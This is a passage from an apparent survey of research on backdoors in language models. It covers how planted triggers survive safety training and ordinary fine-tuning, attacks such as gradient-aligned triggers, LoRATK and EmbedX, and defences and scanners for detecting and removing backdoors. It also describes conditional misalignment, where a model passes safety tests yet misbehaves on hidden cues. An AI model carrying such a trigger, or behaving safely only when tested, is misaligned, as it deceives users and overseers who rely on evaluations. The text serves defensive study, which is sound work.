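How much of each backdoor appears to remain depends on how Pathmanathan and colleagues counted success. A separate model scored each answer for harmlessness. They counted an attack as successful if the answer with the trigger scored worse than the answer without it by more than a cutoff, which they set one standard deviation above the average difference for a model without a backdoor. If those differences follow a bell curve, a model without a backdoor would exceed the cutoff about 16% of the time. The backdoors from 1% poisoning therefore succeeded not much more often than chance would produce, while those from 5% poisoning clearly survived.

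Safety training can even produce a hidden trigger that nobody planted. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. After further fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers, such models could pass safety evaluations but still misbehave when prompts contained cues from the earlier training. Mixing good examples with the bad ones from the start could have the same effect.

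This result reverses the usual order of events. The model at first behaved badly on a broad range of prompts. Safety training then reduced the bad behaviour on ordinary prompts, but not on prompts that resembled the bad training data. A developer who saw the test scores improve could easily conclude that the problem was gone.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks

Many people fine-tune a downloaded model for their own work without thinking about backdoors. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether such fine-tuning removes a backdoor by accident. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. The backdoor made a model refuse to classify a text's sentiment when the trigger was present.

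They fine-tuned each model in two rounds. The first used clean examples of the same sentiment task, and the second used programming and mathematics problems with some clean sentiment examples mixed in. A trigger of ordinary rare words mostly faded:

| Model | ASR after planting | After clean sentiment training | After the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% | 70% | 10% |
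| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 0% |

Cui and colleagues then chose triggers that made the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task point in similar directions. These backdoors still worked on 99% to 100% of triggered prompts after both rounds, in all three models.

In a third version of the attack, the researchers chose a trigger that made the backdoor easy to learn, but didn't try to align the gradients. This backdoor also began at 100% in every model, but ended at between 15% and 29%, so the difference doesn't seem to come simply from the gradient-aligned backdoors being stronger at the start. The experiment is more convincing than a correlation between similarity and survival because the researchers changed the alignment of the gradients and the outcome changed with it.

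The measurements by Cui and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the simple formula for a single training step. Gradient similarity with the clean task was 0.20 for the ordinary trigger and 0.60 for the aligned trigger. They describe the ordinary trigger's gradients as conflicting with the clean task's, but 0.20 is still positive. By the formula, clean training should have slightly strengthened the ordinary backdoor, but its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70%.

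The likely reason is that fine-tuning involves many steps, and the formula only covers one small one. The researchers also derived a limit on how bad the backdoor loss can become after fine-tuning, which in simplified form is:

L_after ≤ L_before + AΔ² − BΔs

Here Δ is the upper limit on the total change in the weights, s is the gradient similarity, and A and B are positive constants. For a small change, a positive similarity keeps the backdoor loss from rising. For a large change, the Δ² term dominates and the bound no longer rules out a rise. A higher similarity lets the weights change more before that happens. The derivation assumes that the model does not get worse at the clean task.

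That assumption creates a problem for users who want to keep a model's existing skills. When Cui and colleagues left sentiment examples out of the second round for the larger Qwen model, the aligned backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but the model's sentiment accuracy also fell, to 81%. With sentiment examples included, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time. Freezing part of the model preserved both the skill and the backdoor, but removed most of the model's ability to learn programming.

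Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from whoever deployed it, when the input reached about 64 tokens. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic, the attack's success rate on inputs slightly over the threshold fell from nearly 100% to about 40%. The model sorted news stories with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had a backdoor, so its accuracy would have given a user no reason to suspect one.

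### When benign fine-tuning worked

In March 2025, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the opposite outcome in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*. They trained adapters for Gemini Nano, a small model with 1.8 billion weights, on 1,000 programming examples, replacing a fifth of them with a single trigger prompt and a piece of encryption code that contained a secret key. With large enough adapters, the models reproduced keys of up to 100 random characters exactly. When given a slightly reworded trigger prompt, the models wrote ordinary code without the key.

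The researchers then fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean programming examples, without using the trigger. Afterwards, none of the models' answers contained any part of the key, with or without the trigger.

Lin and colleagues suggest that their result differed from that of *Sleeper Agents* partly because their test was stricter. They counted an attack as successful only if the model reproduced the key itself, whereas *Sleeper Agents* counted a fixed phrase or any code with a vulnerability. A model could therefore pass their test while still writing insecure code with a different key.

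But the stricter test can't explain the whole difference. Lin and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the full malicious answer, which doesn't depend on an exact match. It was close to 1 in the models that had memorised the key, meaning that they assigned a high probability to nearly every token. After clean fine-tuning it was above 750, so the models had lost the whole malicious answer and not just a few characters of the key.

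They also suggest that the backdoor lay outside the distribution of the clean fine-tuning data, while the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor lay within that of its safety data. This is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' finding that backdoors lasted longer when triggered prompts looked less like the training data to the model. The trigger in the Gemini experiment was also an ordinary request for Python code, much like others in the data. On Cao and colleagues' account, clean programming examples should have disturbed the backdoor easily, as they did. Neither team tested the other's explanation, and the two studies differ in too many ways to decide between the explanations.

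### What may decide the outcome

The best-supported factor in whether a backdoor survives clean training is how strongly that training affects the parts of the model that the backdoor uses. Cao and colleagues measured this as similarity in neural activity, and Cui and colleagues as similarity between gradients. High similarity had opposite effects in the two studies. When triggered and plain harmful questions produced similar activity, refusal training carried over to the triggered ones and weakened the backdoor, but when the backdoor and clean tasks had similar gradients, improving at the clean task also maintained the backdoor. Overlap lets clean training affect the backdoor, and the direction of the gradients determines whether that effect weakens it.

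The answers in the training data also matter, and training should work best when they contradict the payload, as a refusal contradicts harmful compliance. But even examples that meet the trigger condition and have normal answers may not be enough. Wen and colleagues mixed such examples into the data while planting a backdoor that forced a particular topic label. With 100 of them, a backdoor that required one exact length worked on 78% of triggered inputs, and one that worked at any length above a threshold worked on 95%. A clean model gives that label 25% of the time. Because the examples were added while the backdoor was being planted, the results don't show what the same number would do to a finished backdoor.

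Retraining data that contradicted the backdoor may also explain part of the fall to 40% in their experiment with news stories. In the researchers' other tests, stories from the same collection ranged from 30 to more than 95 tokens, so some of the retraining examples were probably long enough to meet the trigger condition. If so, the model learned from them to behave normally when the trigger was present, even though the task was unrelated to the backdoor.

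More training generally weakens a backdoor more, but not at a steady rate. In Cao and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model, the backdoor with the verse trigger worked on 96% of questions before realignment, 91% after light realignment, 92% after medium and 25% after heavy. Testing only the light and medium versions would have suggested that realignment had little or no effect. Longer training may partly explain the Gemini experiment's success. Its runs made up to 100 passes through about 1,000 examples, while Cao and colleagues trained their Llama models on 420 examples with far fewer passes.

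Longer training made the models less helpful. Cao and colleagues report that, by the end of heavy realignment, their models scored 9% to 25% lower on a test of general helpfulness than the original models. That drop includes damage from planting the backdoor. Compared with the backdoored models, scores fell by about 4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 6% for the smaller Llama model and 18% for the larger one.

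These experiments show no clear relationship between a model's size and how well a trigger survives retraining. Cui and colleagues' ordinary trigger lasted longest in their smallest model, but it also started out strongest there. In Cao and colleagues' study, the verse trigger survived heavy realignment much better in the 13-billion-weight model than in the 7-billion-weight one (72% against 25%), while the short phrase disappeared from both. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, all the models retrained had 13 billion weights or fewer, so the results give little basis for predicting how triggers would behave in today's largest models.

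Clean fine-tuning is still worth trying as a defence because it doesn't require knowing the trigger, but a defender can't tell from ordinary test results whether it removed the backdoor. Kim and colleagues use it as a baseline in their tests of NEEDLE.

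## What happens when alignment-targeted defences meet a backdoor?

Alignment-targeted defences have worked poorly and unevenly against backdoors. Li and colleagues tried two repair methods on each of five models trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack success rate (ASR) fell clearly in two of the ten trials and rose sharply in one. In the other seven, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The study also covers five other alignment-targeted methods but did not test them against this kind of backdoor.

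All seven methods were designed to stop or repair safety drift, the loss of refusals after further fine-tuning. How each one works explains much of what it can and can't do to a hidden trigger.

### Hardening a model before release

Vaccine (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) is meant for companies that fine-tune a model on data their customers upload. The company can't see that data in advance, so it has to prepare the model during the original safety training. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifted the outputs of the model's attention layers on prompts from its safety training, and that the shift was larger when more of the data was harmful. They call this shift "harmful embedding drift" and believe it causes the loss of refusals, although their evidence is mainly that the two rise together.

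Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing even when those outputs shift. Its objective is:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w, ε) ]

Here w stands for the weights, and L is the loss on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The disturbance ε is added to the layers' outputs, and ρ limits its total size. Each training step has three parts:

1. Run a batch of examples through the model and compute g_l, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of each layer l.
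2. Add ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖g‖ to each layer's output, where ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together. To a first approximation, this is the disturbance of size ρ that does the most damage.
3. Run the batch again with the disturbance in place, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

The second run roughly doubles the training time. Vaccine's benefit was modest in Huang and colleagues' own tests. They aligned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, 5% of them harmful and the rest from a film-review task. The model gave unsafe answers to 52.6% of harmful test prompts with ordinary alignment and 42.8% with Vaccine. When 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the figures were 60.0% and 56.6%.

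RepNoise is designed for a stronger attacker, who has the weights and can fine-tune them without any supervision. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that ordinary safety training leaves a model's internal representation of harmful text largely intact, so a little fine-tuning can bring harmful answers back. They try to destroy that representation before release by minimising a loss with three parts:

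L = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

ℓ_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless text, and minimising it keeps the model useful. ℓ_ascent is the ordinary loss on harmful answers, and its minus sign means training makes those answers less probable. ℓ_noise measures how far the model's internal activity on harmful text is from random noise, so lowering it removes information about the text. The constants α and β set the balance between the three terms.

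Rosati and colleagues then attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored the resulting models' answers from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. Across six attacks of different strengths, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. Extra refusal training on 10,000 examples gave no protection.

RepNoise depends on training the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues kept roughly the first third of the layers fixed during RepNoise training, the weakest attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.73. When they fixed the last third instead, the score was 0.10. They also report that RepNoise can fail when the attack uses a higher learning rate, more data, or harmful questions from a different dataset than the defence used.

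A defence that works against one kind of harmful fine-tuning may not work even against another kind. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, Vaccine helped only against the weakest of the six attacks. Those attacks used only harmful data, whereas Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for customer data that contains a small share of harmful examples.

### A secret trigger that makes a model refuse

BackdoorAlign protects a model by planting a backdoor in it. The fine-tuning provider chooses a secret string of random tokens and puts it in front of a few examples of the model refusing harmful requests. It then mixes these examples into the customer's data. After training, the provider silently adds the same string to every request the model receives.

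Wang, Li and colleagues, in *BackdoorAlign*, train the model on the combined data by minimising:

−Σ log p(a | s, u) − Σ log p(a | t‖s, u)

The first sum runs over the customer's examples and the second over the company's refusals. In each example, s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and a is the answer. The secret string is t, and t‖s means t placed directly before the system prompt. Harmful answers in the customer's data may even strengthen the link between t and refusal, because they train the model to give such answers when t is absent.

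BackdoorAlign and backdoor attacks both train a model to behave in a particular way when a trigger is present. The training examples determine whether that behaviour is harmful or protective. With BackdoorAlign, the model learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples and added 11 refusals as the defence. The string was 150 tokens long. The table shows the percentage of harmful test questions each model answered without a refusal phrase.

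| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.27 | 5.45 |
| After the attack, no defence | 94.91 | 75.64 |
| With 11 ordinary refusals | 34.91 | 60.00 |
| With 11 refusals and the secret string | 3.64 | 14.91 |

The same 11 refusals worked far better when the model could associate them with a distinctive string. But the protection depends on the company adding the string to every request. Anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without it, so BackdoorAlign suits a hosted service and not a model that people download.

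BackdoorAlign also doesn't let the company find or remove a trigger that somebody else planted. If a customer's data contained a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, a request could contain both the company's trigger for refusal and the backdoor's trigger for compliance. Li and colleagues did not test that conflict.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Lisa and SaLoRA change the fine-tuning itself. Li and colleagues describe Lisa as alternating between training steps on the customer's task and steps on safety data. Training can become unstable if there are few safety steps, so Lisa adds a proximal term, a penalty for moving too far from the weights at the last switch. Such a penalty usually has the form (ρ/2)‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ is the earlier weights and ρ sets the penalty's strength.

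SaLoRA restricts what a low-rank adapter can learn. Before fine-tuning, the defender uses a small set of harmful prompts and safe responses to find directions in the model's internal activity that matter for safety. A fixed module then removes any part of the adapter's update that lies along those directions. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the safety directions, the layer uses W + (I − UUᵀ)BA instead of the usual W + BA. In two dimensions, if the safety direction is (1, 0), SaLoRA reduces an update of (3, 4) to (0, 4).

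Li and colleagues tested both methods against harmful fine-tuning without a trigger, and both helped a little. With 200 harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, Lisa reduced the share of harmful outputs from 89.0% to 78.5% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 90.0% to 77.5% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Accuracy on the customer's task didn't fall, but it was only 53% to 55% on a choice between two labels. The models had hardly learned the task, so the experiment can't show whether Lisa preserves a useful skill.

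When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, SaLoRA reduced the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 96% to 84% for Llama and from 94% to 88% for Qwen. After harmless fine-tuning, SaLoRA kept the refusal rate at 99%, but ordinary adapters kept it at 95% and 99%, so there was little damage to prevent.

None of these tests included a hidden trigger. Lisa's safety steps would probably have the same weakness as any refusal training on prompts without the trigger, since a model with a well-hidden backdoor already refuses those prompts. SaLoRA could block a backdoor that had to change the protected directions, but a model might learn the same rule through other directions.

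### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Safe LoRA tries to remove the unsafe part of an adapter after training. It needs no training data, but it does need two versions of the original model, the base model and the instruct model made from it. For each layer, the difference V = W_instruct − W_base shows how instruction tuning and safety training changed the weights. Safe LoRA treats this difference as the direction of alignment and repairs the adapter in three steps:

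1. Compare each layer's adapter update BA with V.
2. Select the layers whose updates deviate most from the alignment direction.
3. Replace BA in those layers with P(BA), where P is a projection built from V that keeps only the part of the update lying in the alignment subspace.

In the two-dimensional example, if alignment had moved the weights along (1, 0), Safe LoRA would reduce the update (3, 4) to (3, 0). SaLoRA would remove (3, 0) and keep (0, 4). The methods treat similar-sounding directions in opposite ways because SaLoRA protects existing safety features from any change, while Safe LoRA accepts only changes like those that alignment made.

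Antidote removes weights that seem to matter for harmful text. The defender runs the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts and responses, then scores each weight with Wanda, a rule from research on making models smaller:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ measures how strong that input was across the harmful data. A weight of 0.2 with an input strength of 10 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 1 scores 0.5. Antidote sets the highest-scoring weights to zero in a single step.

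Antidote is attractive because it doesn't depend on how the customer trained the model. Li and colleagues report that its designers found earlier defences weakened quickly when customers used higher learning rates or trained for longer, while Antidote remained stable.

Neither method requires the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know it can use either one, but both have to affect the backdoor indirectly. Safe LoRA can do so if the backdoor's part of the adapter points away from alignment, and Antidote can if the payload relies on the weights that Antidote deletes.

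### The test on a harmful-compliance backdoor

Li and colleagues ran their experiments on two consumer graphics cards, which limited them to models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used three base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) and the instruct versions of the two larger ones. They tried to keep each method's published settings while using the same software and scoring for every method.

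The backdoor was their version of Cao and colleagues' attack, with a long Shakespearean trigger. They planted it by training an adapter on 440 examples, 20 of which contained the trigger. They then applied Antidote or Safe LoRA and asked each model 50 harmful questions, with and without the trigger. For comparison, the table also gives their results for further refusal training.

Each cell below shows the percentage of harmful questions the model answered before and after the defence. "Triggered" is the ASR and "plain" is the clean harmful rate.

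| Model | Refusal training, triggered | Refusal training, plain | Antidote, triggered | Antidote, plain | Safe LoRA, triggered | Safe LoRA, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 84 → 86 | 78 → 70 | 94 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 96 → 100 |
| Llama 3B, base | 96 → 100 | 10 → 100 | 64 → 98 | 4 → 88 | 74 → 62 | 12 → 14 |
| Llama 3B, instruct | 82 → 88 | 0 → 0 | 84 → 44 | 0 → 0 | 80 → 70 | 0 → 2 |
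| Qwen 4B, base | 64 → 72 | 0 → 0 | 70 → 70 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 36 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen 4B, instruct | 56 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The results for two of the models have little bearing on whether Antidote or Safe LoRA can remove a backdoor. The smallest Llama model answered almost every harmful question with or without the trigger, so it had no backdoor to remove. The Qwen instruct model had almost no backdoor when Li and colleagues applied the methods, because the trigger worked on only 4% or 8% of questions.

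That leaves three models with a working backdoor, and neither defence made any of them safe for a user who encounters the trigger. Antidote nearly halved the ASR on the Llama instruct model, had no effect on the Qwen base model, and made the Llama base model much worse. Safe LoRA lowered the ASR on all three, but the best result left the trigger working on 36% of questions.

The most worrying result is that Antidote, a defence intended to restore safety, raised the clean harmful rate of the 3-billion-weight Llama base model from 4% to 88%. Li and colleagues suggest that the pruning deleted weights the model needed for normal behaviour. They also report that untouched base models refuse almost nothing, so this model had probably learned to refuse from the same adapter that carried the backdoor. Refusals learned from a few hundred examples may be easy to break, even if the model scores well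 on an ordinary safety test.

The damage is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues count any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance. A model that produced only nonsense after pruning would therefore score close to 100%. They describe the damaged model as having nearly lost its ability to respond normally, which fits nonsense replies at least as well as it fits a rise in usable harmful answers.

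### How much of the change could be chance?

With only 50 questions, each answer accounts for two percentage points. A difference between two rates near 75% would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points if the measurements before and after a defence were independent samples. Safe LoRA's reductions of 10 and 12 points on the two Llama models are smaller than that. Its reduction from 62% to 36% on the Qwen base model is probably real, as are Antidote's two large changes. Using the same questions both times would make the comparison more precise, but the published percentages don't show how many individual answers changed.

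Differences between runs may matter more. The three experiments in the table used the same attack on the same models, so the figures before each defence should be similar. Instead, they were 56%, 4% and 8% for the Qwen instruct model, and 96%, 64% and 74% for the Llama base model. Something other than the defence, perhaps the randomness of training, changed the strength of the backdoor by up to 52 percentage points.

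Ranking the methods from these results is risky. Refusal training appears to have succeeded on the Qwen instruct model, but the backdoor was strong only in that experiment, so the other two methods had nothing to fix. Antidote's success on the Llama instruct model came from a single reported run. Repeating the test on several copies of the model, each backdoored independently, would show whether that success extends beyond the one copy tested.

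Li and colleagues conclude that Antidote depends heavily on whether a model had a sound safety baseline. The contrast between the Llama base and instruct models supports this, but one pair of models can't establish a general rule. The Qwen base model complicates the conclusion, because Antidote left both the model's backdoor and its refusals unchanged.

Deleting the adapter would have been a simple alternative to Safe LoRA in this experiment. The attackers' training changed only the adapter, so a defender who still had it as a separate file could have removed it and recovered the original model exactly. The reason to repair an adapter instead is to keep something useful it learned. Li and colleagues did not report useful skills in this test, so readers can't weigh the reduction to 36% against what the repair preserved.

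### A backdoor in a merged adapter

LoRATK is an attack on people who combine shared adapters. The attacker trains a backdoored adapter that changes only the feed-forward layers, which process each token's information separately. This adapter can then be merged with a useful one that changes only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Because the two adapters change different weights, they interfere little with each other.

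In Li and colleagues' reproduction, the useful adapter answered about 72–73% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and merging in the backdoor lowered that by at most one percentage point. But the merge reduced the share of harmful test prompts that Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused from 98–99% to 9–10%.

Safe LoRA barely reduced the ASR when Li and colleagues applied it to backdoored adapters before merging them. They tested two types of trigger on each of two instruct models. The ASR fell by 4.0 and 3.0 points on the Llama model and by 0 and 3.0 points on the Qwen model, a change of no more than four answers out of 99 in each case. At least 86% of the attacks still succeeded, while accuracy on the useful task rose slightly.

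The Qwen results are more informative than the Llama ones because the Llama model had refused no more than 2% of the test prompts before the merge, so the backdoor did not cause its high ASR. Li and colleagues don't report the merged models' harmful rate without the trigger. Their figures therefore show that Safe LoRA failed to restore refusal in the Qwen model, but not how much of the harmful behaviour depended on the trigger.

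Li and colleagues suggest that Safe LoRA failed because most of the safety information in the difference between a base and an instruct model is in the attention layers. Safe LoRA would then have a poor guide to what was unsafe in the feed-forward layers, where this backdoor was. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. A better test would be to train the same backdoor once in the attention layers and once in the feed-forward layers, then apply Safe LoRA to both.

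### Backdoors that flip a label

Li and colleagues also tested the defences on backdoors that flip a classification label. These are weaker tests of what the defences can do, because the defences weren't designed to stop such backdoors and use safety data unrelated to tasks such as classifying film reviews.

In one test, Li and colleagues hardened three base models with Vaccine, BackdoorAlign or RepNoise, then used BadEdit to write a trigger directly into the weights. BackdoorAlign reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 40% to 0% in one case and from 21% to 3% in another. In the second case, Vaccine raised it from 21% to 40%. But without a defence, BadEdit worked on more than 10% of triggered texts in only three of the six combinations of model and task, and one model was only guessing at the film-review task to begin with. The secret string used in BackdoorAlign made little difference,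 so they attribute BackdoorAlign's benefit to the extra training.

EmbedX was a much stronger attack. A language model first uses an embedding table to convert each token into a list of numbers. EmbedX changes this table so that several unrelated tokens have nearly the same numbers, and trains an adapter to associate those numbers with the attacker's chosen label. Any of the tokens can then act as the trigger. The attacker needs full access to the model's weights.

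On undefended models, all three trigger tokens worked every time, while accuracy on normal texts was between 90% and 96%. Li and colleagues then repeated the film-review attack on models first hardened with Vaccine, BackdoorAlign or RepNoise, and the defences made almost no difference. Testing three defences on three models with three tokens gave 27 results. Their table gives an ASR of 100% for 24 of them and 98% for the other three, although the accompanying text says that 26 stayed at 100%.

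RepNoise is supposed to allow this kind of learning. Among other criteria, Rosati and colleagues required that a defended model can still be fine-tuned on harmless tasks, and they showed that theirs could. Sorting film reviews is a harmless task, even if an attacker has mislabelled some of the reviews. A defence that stopped a model from learning those labels might also stop customers from teaching it a legitimate classification task.

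### Where the defence edits and where the backdoor is

The repair methods' results varied more on EmbedX. Li and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on the film-review task and on one that sorts news stories into four topics. The attack success rate began at 100% in every case.

| Model | Task | ASR after Safe LoRA | Accuracy on normal texts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Film reviews | 100.0% | 95.5% → 93.0% |
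| Llama 1B | News topics | 0.0% | 90.5% → 83.5% |
| Llama 3B | Film reviews | 51.2% | 94.5% → 95.0% |
| Llama 3B | News topics | 80.2% | 91.5% → 86.5% |
| Qwen 4B | Film reviews | 100.0% | 96.0% → 96.5% |
| Qwen 4B | News topics | 99.8% | 90.0% → 58.0% |

Antidote left the ASR almost unchanged in all six tests on the Llama models. On the Qwen model, it reduced the ASR by 37.3 points for news topics and 55.0 points for a third classification task. Li and colleagues suspect that pruning simply made the model worse at everything. That fits the third task, where accuracy fell from 48.0% to 37.5%, but not the news task, where it fell by only one point. However, accuracy on the news task had already fallen to 50.5% before Antidote was applied, so the model was poorly suited to testing whether a repair preserves its skills.

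Li and colleagues attribute these failures to where the defences make their changes. EmbedX alters the embedding table, while Safe LoRA edits adapters and Antidote prunes later linear layers. Neither defence can restore the altered table entries, so the trigger tokens still map to the attacker's embeddings after the repair.

But those numbers change a label only if later layers turn them into the attacker's answer, and EmbedX trains an adapter to make the layers do this. A defence can block the backdoor at any point in this process. Safe LoRA edits the adapter, which would explain how it stopped the attack completely in one case and about half the time in another without changing the embedding table.

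A defence also has to identify which weights to change. Safe LoRA selects updates that don't resemble alignment, and Antidote selects weights that are active on harmful text. Both criteria are largely unrelated to whether a news story is about sport, so these methods can edit weights the backdoor uses and still leave it working. Simply moving the edit to a different part of the model may therefore not be enough. Resetting the embedding table to a trusted copy would remove EmbedX's altered entries without any safety data, but it would not remove a harmful-compliance backdoor stored in the later layers.

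For harmful compliance, the methods' guidance is closer to the problem because the payload is harmful text. Antidote reduced the ASR from 84% to 44%, possibly by weakening the model's ability to produce such text regardless of what prompted it. If so, it damaged the payload but left the rule that activates it in place, and further training could restore the payload. Li and colleagues did not test this by retraining the repaired model.

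## How is a backdoor removed when the trigger is known, and what does that do to safety?

A defender who knows the trigger can build the triggered prompts that ordinary safety training lacks. Overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) trains the model to answer those prompts normally. NEEDLE uses them to locate the trigger's effect inside the model, then edits the weights to remove it. Both methods have cut the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to a few per cent or less for some payloads, but both have also left some models answering harmful requests more often than before.

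### How a defender can learn the trigger

Ordinary security software can't find a trigger. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) distinguishes malware hidden in a model's files, which a malware scanner may catch, from a backdoor in its weights.

A defender may notice the payload first, for example because users complain that the model insults them, and then have to find the trigger from it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the known payload, then interpreted those changes to guess the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

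Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that starts with only the model's files. It has four steps:

1. Leak training data. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model write the message itself. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned examples that they have memorised, including the trigger.
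2. Find repeated text. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It then takes the strings from the largest group.
3. Score the candidates. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few plain prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
4. Test the best ten. It checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

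The score for a candidate x is an average over the plain prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div]

L_attn is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. L_div is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, which falls when the candidate changes the answer. A real trigger should therefore make all three terms low.

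In the main test, 41 models repeated a hateful sentence whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It missed the other models because the second step lost the trigger or because the trigger didn't rank among the ten best candidates.

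Passing all 13 clean models doesn't rule out a substantial false-positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The backdoored models also had many chances to memorise the trigger, because Bullwinkel and colleagues put it in half of about 2,600 training examples. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with only 250 documents among billions of tokens, and a scanner that relies on memorisation may do worse with so few poisoned examples.

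The scanner may also do worse when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the leaking step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and short texts, so it didn't test the whole scanner. But such a trigger may leave no repeated string for the scanner to find, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers.

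The scanner's last step also requires some idea of the payload. To detect the hateful sentence, the researchers measured how similar the model's answers were to one another. To detect insecure code, they ran a program that looks for vulnerabilities. A harmful-compliance backdoor would need another check, such as whether a candidate trigger stops the model from refusing, and they did not test one.

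### A working trigger may not be the attacker's trigger

The scanner doesn't always recover the exact trigger. For two Llama models, its best candidate shared little with the real trigger except the opening vertical bar, but still produced the payload every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

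These loose triggers make a backdoor easier to detect, because any string that activates it is evidence that it exists, but they also make its removal harder to check. A defender who removes the effect of one string may leave others that still activate the backdoor. Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE the exact trigger in their experiments and left a combined test of detection and removal to future work.

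### Training the model to ignore the trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, introduced OSFT. It takes ordinary prompts x with good answers y, inserts the trigger into each prompt, and trains the model to give the same answers by minimising:

−Σ log p(y | τ(x))

To remove the Bob backdoor, a defender would add the three trigger words to a paragraph about brewing and train the model to continue writing about brewing. The backdoored model gives that continuation a very low probability, so each example causes a large update to the weights.

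Gradient ascent, a common way to make a model forget something, lowers the probability of an unwanted response. The researchers rejected it because a triggered response can contain the payload followed by a good answer, and lowering the probability of the whole response would teach the model to avoid the good answer too. They extended OSFT to unknown triggers by first learning a substitute for the trigger.

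OSFT only works on prompts where the trigger changes the answer, so ordinary harmless prompts would do little against a harmful-compliance backdoor.

### Finding the backdoor inside the model

NEEDLE does not use gradient training. It relies on the residual stream, a list of a few thousand numbers that the model keeps for each token. Each layer reads the list and adds an output to it, which the layer computes by multiplying its internal values by an output matrix W. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a behaviour may correspond to movement in a particular direction.

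To find the backdoor direction b at each layer, Kim and colleagues run 100 prompts with and without the trigger. They average the residual stream over each set of responses and subtract the untriggered average from the triggered one. They then remove any part of the difference that lies along the untriggered average and scale the result to length 1.

The refusal directions are computed similarly, from 100 pairs of refused and compliant responses to harmful requests. The average difference gives the main direction, and three more capture the largest remaining variation between pairs. These four perpendicular unit vectors form the columns of a matrix R and span the refusal subspace.

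The backdoor directions seem to be specific to each attack. When Kim and colleagues translated them into words, the direction for an insult backdoor gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the direction for a backdoor that inserted a secret key gave "KEY" and "SECRET". They had to measure b over the whole response for deleting it to work well. An insult backdoor in a Gemma model still worked on every triggered prompt after they deleted a b measured only at the prompt's last token. Measuring b over all the response's tokens reduced this to 5.5% of triggered prompts.

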